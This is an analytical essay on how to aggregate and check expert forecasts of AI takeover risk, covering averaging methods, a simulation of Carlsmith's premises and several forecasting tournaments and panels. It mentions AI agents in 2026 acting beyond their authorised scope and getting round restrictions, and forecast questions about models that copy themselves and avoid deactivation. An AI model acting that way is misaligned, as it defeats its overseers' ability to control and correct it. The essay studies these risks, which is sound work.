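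The geometric mean of odds has a good record on questions with known answers. Satopää and his co-authors (2014) tested several rules on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and it was more accurate than the mean or the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of average. Nobody can run this test on takeovers, where an extreme answer may come from strong evidence or from a strong opinion.

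Sometimes none of these averages is right. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence, and both come down to 25%. As *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains, their combined evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than either estimate. If they had both started at 10% and come up to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. The correct figure depends on how people reached their answers, and a poll that collects only numbers doesn't record that.

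### Multiplying each person's answers first

Suppose three people answer a poll about two steps. In a second version, the first and third people swap their answers to the second step.

| | Original answers | Second-step answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% × 90% = 81% | 90% × 10% = 9% |
| Second person | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Third person | 10% × 10% = 1% | 10% × 90% = 9% |
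| Mean of the products | 36% | 14% |
| Median of the products | 25% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the products | 20% | 13% |
| Product of the mean answers | 25% | 25% |
| Product of the median answers | 25% | 25% |

In both versions, the three answers to each step are 90%, 50% and 10%, so multiplying the average for each step gives 25% both times. But the median of the three people's overall estimates falls from 25% in the original to 9% after the swap, a difference the step averages don't show.

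The mean of the products is higher than the product of the means when people who give high answers to one step also tend to give high answers to the other, and lower when they tend to give low ones. In polls about takeover, the answers mostly seem to be positively correlated, as they were among Carlsmith's reviewers, so multiplying the mean answers will usually understate the group's mean estimate. Medians don't follow such a simple rule, but multiplying them can be just as misleading, as the gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% showed.

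Organisers should therefore multiply each person's answers first and average the products afterwards, which Mowshowitz's separate Twitter polls didn't allow.

### Froolow's simulation

Froolow deliberately separated each person's answers to the survey based on Carlsmith's premises. The resulting essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, concludes that the best estimate of the risk from an AI that escapes human control is about 1.6%, and that we probably live in a world where it is below 3%.

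Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the universe seems to offer many places for intelligent life, yet nobody has seen any sign of it beyond Earth. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of planets with life. They usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

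A toy example from Sandberg and colleagues shows how multiplying single estimates can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around any one star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But when a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

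They then did something similar with published estimates. They drew one estimate for each factor at random and multiplied them, so a single result might combine one author's view of planets with another's view of evolution. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the results were below one.

Froolow had a computer pick a random survey respondent's answer for each of the six steps, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average answers for each step had given 18.7%. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

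The essay's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out in a chain. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. This correctly explains why so many of the products are small, but it doesn't show that 1.6% is the right summary of them.

### What lowered the estimate

Froolow ran a simulation that mixed different people's answers, then summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds. Figures in Froolow's replies to readers make it possible to separate the effects of these two steps.

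| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowers the mean by nearly half and the geometric mean of odds by about a third. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result much more, by a factor of six or more. Most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average rather than the simulation.

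One reader noticed that the mean could be calculated without the simulation. When a computer draws the answers independently, the mean of the products approaches the product of the mean answers, which was 9.7%.

Another reader objected to this mixing, using an example of two people. An optimist gives each of six steps 10%, and a pessimist gives each 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two at random to answer each step, only one draw in 32 takes all six answers from the same person, and the mean falls to 2.6%. The other 31 draws represent someone who agrees with the optimist about some steps and the pessimist about the rest. But people who disagree this consistently probably see the world differently, and whichever of them is wrong about the first step is probably wrong about the others too.

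Froolow called this the strongest argument against using the method on AI risk. He found more correlations between the survey answers than chance would produce, but thought they mostly involved the question about how hard it is to make AI safe. Merging some closely linked steps to leave four had made little difference to the geometric mean of odds. For the optimist and the pessimist, Froolow preferred the geometric mean of odds, 0.4%, because the arithmetic mean would hardly change if the optimist said 1% instead of one in a million.

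The geometric mean of odds has the opposite problem, since it can depend almost entirely on how close the lowest answer is to zero. The lowest and highest overall estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, 0.00002% and roughly 77%, have a mean of 38.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.08%. If the lowest reviewer had said 0.1%, still a very confident denial, the mean would barely have changed, but the geometric mean of odds would have been 5.5%. People probably can't tell 0.1% from 0.00002% well enough to justify that difference.

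The survey's result was also sensitive to extreme answers. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and Froolow accepted this as an important limitation. Even one answer of 0%, left unchanged, would have made the original figure zero.

Another objection was that the simulation makes the multiple-stage fallacy worse, because each underestimate lowers many of the simulated products. Froolow replied that the essay took Carlsmith's list of steps as given and that doubts about the list would need a separate essay.

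### Whether a spread of opinions is a spread of risks

The analogy with the Fermi paradox also fails because an average can give the probability of takeover but not the probability that we are alone. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. If a coin toss decided whether the risk of takeover was 3% or 33%, the probability of takeover would be 18%, the average of the two.

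The same is true of the toy example in Sandberg and colleagues. Allowing for uncertainty greatly raises the chance of an empty galaxy, but the average chance that a civilisation arises around any particular star remains one in a billion. A takeover is a single event, like a civilisation arising around one star, so being unsure about its probability is no reason to lower the estimate.

A reader showed that Froolow's own results conflict with the 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated cases. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in such a world, those cases alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk.

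It is also doubtful that the simulated cases represent worlds we might live in. Because the survey took only one number per question, an answer of 50% could mean that the respondent thought a step was either almost certain or almost impossible, but didn't know which. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% to every question for that reason, the simulation would have given the same result 5,000 times and so shown no uncertainty. The simulation measures disagreement between people, which may be larger or smaller than the uncertainty each of them feels.

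Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, using a model where catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that a person with no reason to prefer one estimate to another should put the probability of catastrophe higher than it first appears. Froolow considered uncertainty about a chain of steps and got a lower figure, so accounting for uncertainty can either raise or lower the estimate.

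### Which figure a decision needs

The mean suits most decisions about whether to pay for protection, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. One reader illustrated this with a bet that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with an equal chance of each. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you should bet as if it were the mean, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down good bets.

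Froolow answered that the preference for the geometric mean of odds was weak, and that people should look at the whole distribution instead of any single average. That is sensible advice, but accepting it means abandoning most of the argument for the essay's headline figure of 1.6%.

The mean also needs care, because it treats every respondent as equally likely to be right. If one person in ten says 50%, the group's mean can't fall below 5%, however low the other nine answers are. Someone who thinks that person has only a 2% chance of being right should let the answer add one percentage point to the group's figure rather than five. It is better to state this judgement about the respondents openly than to choose a different average.

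Some decisions depend on a quantity that isn't proportional to the probability, such as the expected wait before a takeover. Suppose two experts put the chance of a takeover at 10% and 0.1% a year, and that these rates stay constant. The expected wait is 10 years under the first estimate and 1,000 under the second. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected wait is 505 years, but averaging the probabilities first gives about 20. It is safer to work out the consequences of each estimate separately and average those.

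The spread matters most to someone deciding whether to investigate further. Froolow's analogy is a house whose risk of fire is 50% a year if an electrician called Smith did the wiring, and 1% otherwise. An owner who knows only that the average risk is 10% might buy expensive insurance, but would do better to find out who did the wiring. Froolow concluded that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and especially whether people could contain a system that was already misbehaving.

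This advice applies only if there is something to discover, like the electrician's name, and a spread of opinions doesn't show that there is. Organisers could ask about this directly by having each respondent estimate the probability that making AI safe will turn out to be very hard, and then answer the remaining steps twice, once assuming that it is and once assuming that it isn't. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much that respondent expects to learn from finding out how hard it is.

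## Checking the estimates against other forecasts and against events

Nobody can score a takeover forecast yet, but there are two indirect checks. Other groups have answered related questions, and some shorter-term predictions by the same kinds of people now have known outcomes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its tournament from June to October 2022. FRI (2025) counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Some accounts swap these two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the main questions about AI, which fits FRI's count. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to improve their forecasts and written explanations. FRI paid for accuracy, using reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, and gave prizes for good explanations.

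The table gives the median answers about AI, as Hadshar reports them. The experts here are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
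| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Recruitment may explain some of this difference. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts from all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how people judge risk in general.

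Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, under the demanding definition described earlier, had arrived by 2070. The median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Even when assuming AGI, superforecasters gave a lower median than experts had given without that assumption. The follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so the true effect of the assumption may be smaller.

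Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of debate, despite payments for sharing good arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They also note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

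There are also more mundane explanations. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then no longer remembered the details of the original forecast well. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated disagreements in comment threads. A better test would give a few people more time and make sure they talked to one another.

### The adversarial collaboration

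FRI ran such a test in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

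The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and find questions whose answers would change their minds. (Researchers call this adversarial collaboration.)

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

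| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions contributed little even to the small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

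Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the lists were similar. One of the sceptics' main arguments was that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about which outcome requires many conditions, and eight weeks of organised discussion didn't settle the question between the two groups.

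Commenters disagreed about what to conclude from the failure to persuade. One, responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, argued that an argument is probably weak if intelligent people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded by it, and added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased because their work matters enormously if they are right. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on long theoretical arguments, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The concerned group's reliance on such arguments may therefore reflect the position they were defending rather than how they usually think.

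### How much the short-term questions explained

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and turned the best into precise forecasts. Each person estimated the chance of an event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then used the rules of probability to calculate the risk if it didn't happen. The table gives the medians for four of the questions, with the concerned group's figure first and the sceptics' second.

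| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild" | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% |
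| AI systems kill large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |

The top row describes one of the best questions for reducing disagreement between the groups. For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer should reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (roughly 5%). Most of the disagreement would remain after 2030 whatever the testers found.

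Mathematically, no question could have moved the sceptics far on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A surprise could still change a sceptic's mind completely, but the sceptic must think that surprise unlikely beforehand.

The row about deadly events is relevant to takeover chains because it covers whether earlier disasters would make the final one more or less likely. Participants answered one version of the question in about ten minutes and a more careful version in about an hour. Assuming the events happened, the concerned group's median risk was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the careful one. The first figure was higher than the group's estimate assuming the events didn't happen, and the second was lower. The difference in wording might explain some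 of this, but informed people apparently have no stable view on whether disasters would show that AI is dangerous or frighten society into preventing something worse. Respondents need such a view to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, which is conditional on AI systems having already done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. These were AI safety researchers for the concerned group and other superforecasters for the sceptics. This helps explain why the disagreement persists, but it doesn't show what evidence would change those people's minds.

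The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

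That last question is the closest to takeover, although some respondents may have pictured a transfer of power that people wanted. The answers suggest that forecasts with a deadline such as 2070 miss much of what the two groups agree on. The sceptics seem to doubt that AI will overtake human power soon after it overtakes human ability, more than they doubt that it ever will.

### Current estimates of catastrophe

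The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts for forecasts and had 339 of them when it started in 2025. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, assuming different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

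| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming a given rate of progress is like setting Carlsmith's first premise to 100%. To get a single forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely each scenario is and average the results, weighted by those likelihoods.

LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance of one by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. So the superforecasters on this panel expect serious harm from AI, and forecasters elsewhere who gave low estimates of extinction don't necessarily think AI is harmless.

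The panel's forecasts vary widely around their medians. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of forecasts about takeover, a simulation like Froolow's, which uses only the differences between people's best guesses, leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

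*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts described earlier, gives much higher figures. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy.

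The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and spreading by themselves. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. These figures are means, not medians. The 24 risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

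The two panels can be compared roughly. LEAP's experts thought that if a smaller disaster happened by 2050, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031. The larger survey gave 21.5% for a single category of risk over nearly the same period, although its death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Its use of means and its inclusion of damage to democracy could explain much of the difference. Support theory suggests that asking about 24 dangers one at a time may also have raised the estimates, because it splits "harm from AI" into vivid components.

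Neither panel estimated the probability of takeover. LEAP's question would exclude a takeover that killed less than 10% of humanity, but it could include a war or plague in which people used AI as a weapon and stayed in charge. The risk of takeover might be higher or lower than LEAP's figure, and no simple adjustment converts one into the other. The larger survey's question is even further from takeover, because a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to meet its definition of catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times as much damage, and the damage must come from AI systems seeking power.

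The same problem affects the adversarial collaboration. A million-year collapse is a much narrower outcome than takeover, since AI systems that took control might keep the economy growing. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe because they had come to think that takeover was a more likely result.

### Forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

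| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. Language models improved faster than expected, which probably affected all four results, so the misses aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

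An earlier series of forecasts gave similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were too low, and they had considered some of the actual scores very unlikely. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers' predictions were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

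In the tournament, both groups overestimated progress on clean energy, so neither consistently underestimates new technology. The experts were further off on clean energy. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

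The typical individual did no better than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which gives some support for polling groups. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so if everybody misjudges a takeover for the same reason, the median will be wrong too.

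These results are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' doubts about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but they have much less bearing on the later steps. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. If their only mistake was about the speed of progress, correcting it would bring their estimate to about 1%, not to the concerned group's 20%.

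### Whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy

FRI tested whether the participants who forecast the near future most accurately were more or less worried about catastrophe than the others. Their views on risk would deserve extra weight if their skill also applied to distant catastrophes. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

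This result means that sceptics can't say the best forecasters in the tournament gave low estimates, and people who expected fast AI progress can't claim that their success there supports their views on extinction. Forecasting skill could still be related to views on risk, because the 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. If only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting ability and the rest were luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between ability and views on risk would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3), which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 169 people.

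Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, another possible sign of skill, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among experts in the top fifth, though there were only five such experts. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know one another's views from years of discussion. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

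Little evidence exists on the accuracy of forecasts over several decades. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research covers questions about world politics up to two years ahead. In one large tournament, the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead could beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

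The study shows that long-range forecasts can be informative, but it covered slow-moving variables in world politics, for which the past is a useful guide. A takeover would be sudden by comparison, and forecasters have no past frequency to start from. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 1% risk of takeover from a 20% one.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years ahead, which would at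 least show sooner which kinds of forecaster understand the technology best.

### Which steps have gained evidence

Events can also change the probability of individual steps. The probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, has risen the most since he put it at 65% in 2021. Progress on difficult mental tasks has been faster than either group of forecasters expected, and companies now build agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. The fact that companies build agents is also evidence for his second premise, about incentives, although they could want agents without wanting every feature in his definition of APS systems.

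In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Developers didn't want this behaviour, and their training and safeguards failed to prevent it, so these cases bear most directly on the third premise, which says that it is much harder to build safe APS systems than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. They are also evidence about planning, since an agent that gets round a restriction has usually found a method nobody gave it.

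The less likely such cases would have been if the premise were false, the more they should raise an estimate of it. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, and thinks the cases had a 90% chance of happening if it is true. They also give the cases a 60% chance if it is false, because early products often have faults that engineers later fix. The 40% then rises to 50%, and Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. With 30% in place of the 60%, the premise would rise to 67% and the total to 8.6%.

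An agent can also exceed its authorised scope without seeking power in Carlsmith's sense, for example by misunderstanding an instruction, or by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish a narrow task and then stopping. His fourth premise requires systems to seek power because of a problem with their objectives and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The questions from the adversarial collaboration set thresholds closer to such incidents, but a single break-in doesn't show that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Developers who pause a system to repair it have not clearly tried to "disable or destroy" it, so people could disagree about whether the question with that wording had resolved.

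The fifth premise, that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly everyone, has gained the least evidence. If people notice an agent's behaviour and stop it, that shows they can contain a system of that ability, but not that they could contain a far more capable one. People also can't count the cases they miss.

Government action is similarly hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's released models. This is a reason for optimism about containment, because it shows that a government can act quickly against an AI product. But the order went to a company that could obey it, while the fifth premise concerns systems that are already acting against people's wishes.

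Confirming the early steps wouldn't bring Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' estimate closer together. The table sets some premises to 100%, then multiplies Carlsmith's original figures and Good Judgment's final medians separately.

| Premises taken as certain | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9% | 0.3% | 34 |
| 1 to 3 | 24.7% | 0.5% | 49 |

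The ratio grows because the superforecasters already gave the early premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They were also supposed to assume the early premises were true when estimating the later ones, so confirming the early premises shouldn't by itself change the later estimates. Those estimates should change only in response to new information about *how* the early premises came true, such as whether developers had quickly repaired the faults they found.

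Asking forecasters the same questions again could test Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little when they only suppose that earlier steps have happened. LEAP repeated a question to its panel for the first time in its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and Good Judgment could do the same with Carlsmith's premises. If the same forecasters now accepted the first two premises as fact and gave much higher answers to the fifth, it might be because in 2023 they had not fully imagined the first two being true. Organisers would also have to ask what else had changed the forecasters' minds, since they have learned much more since 2023 than the truth of those two premises.
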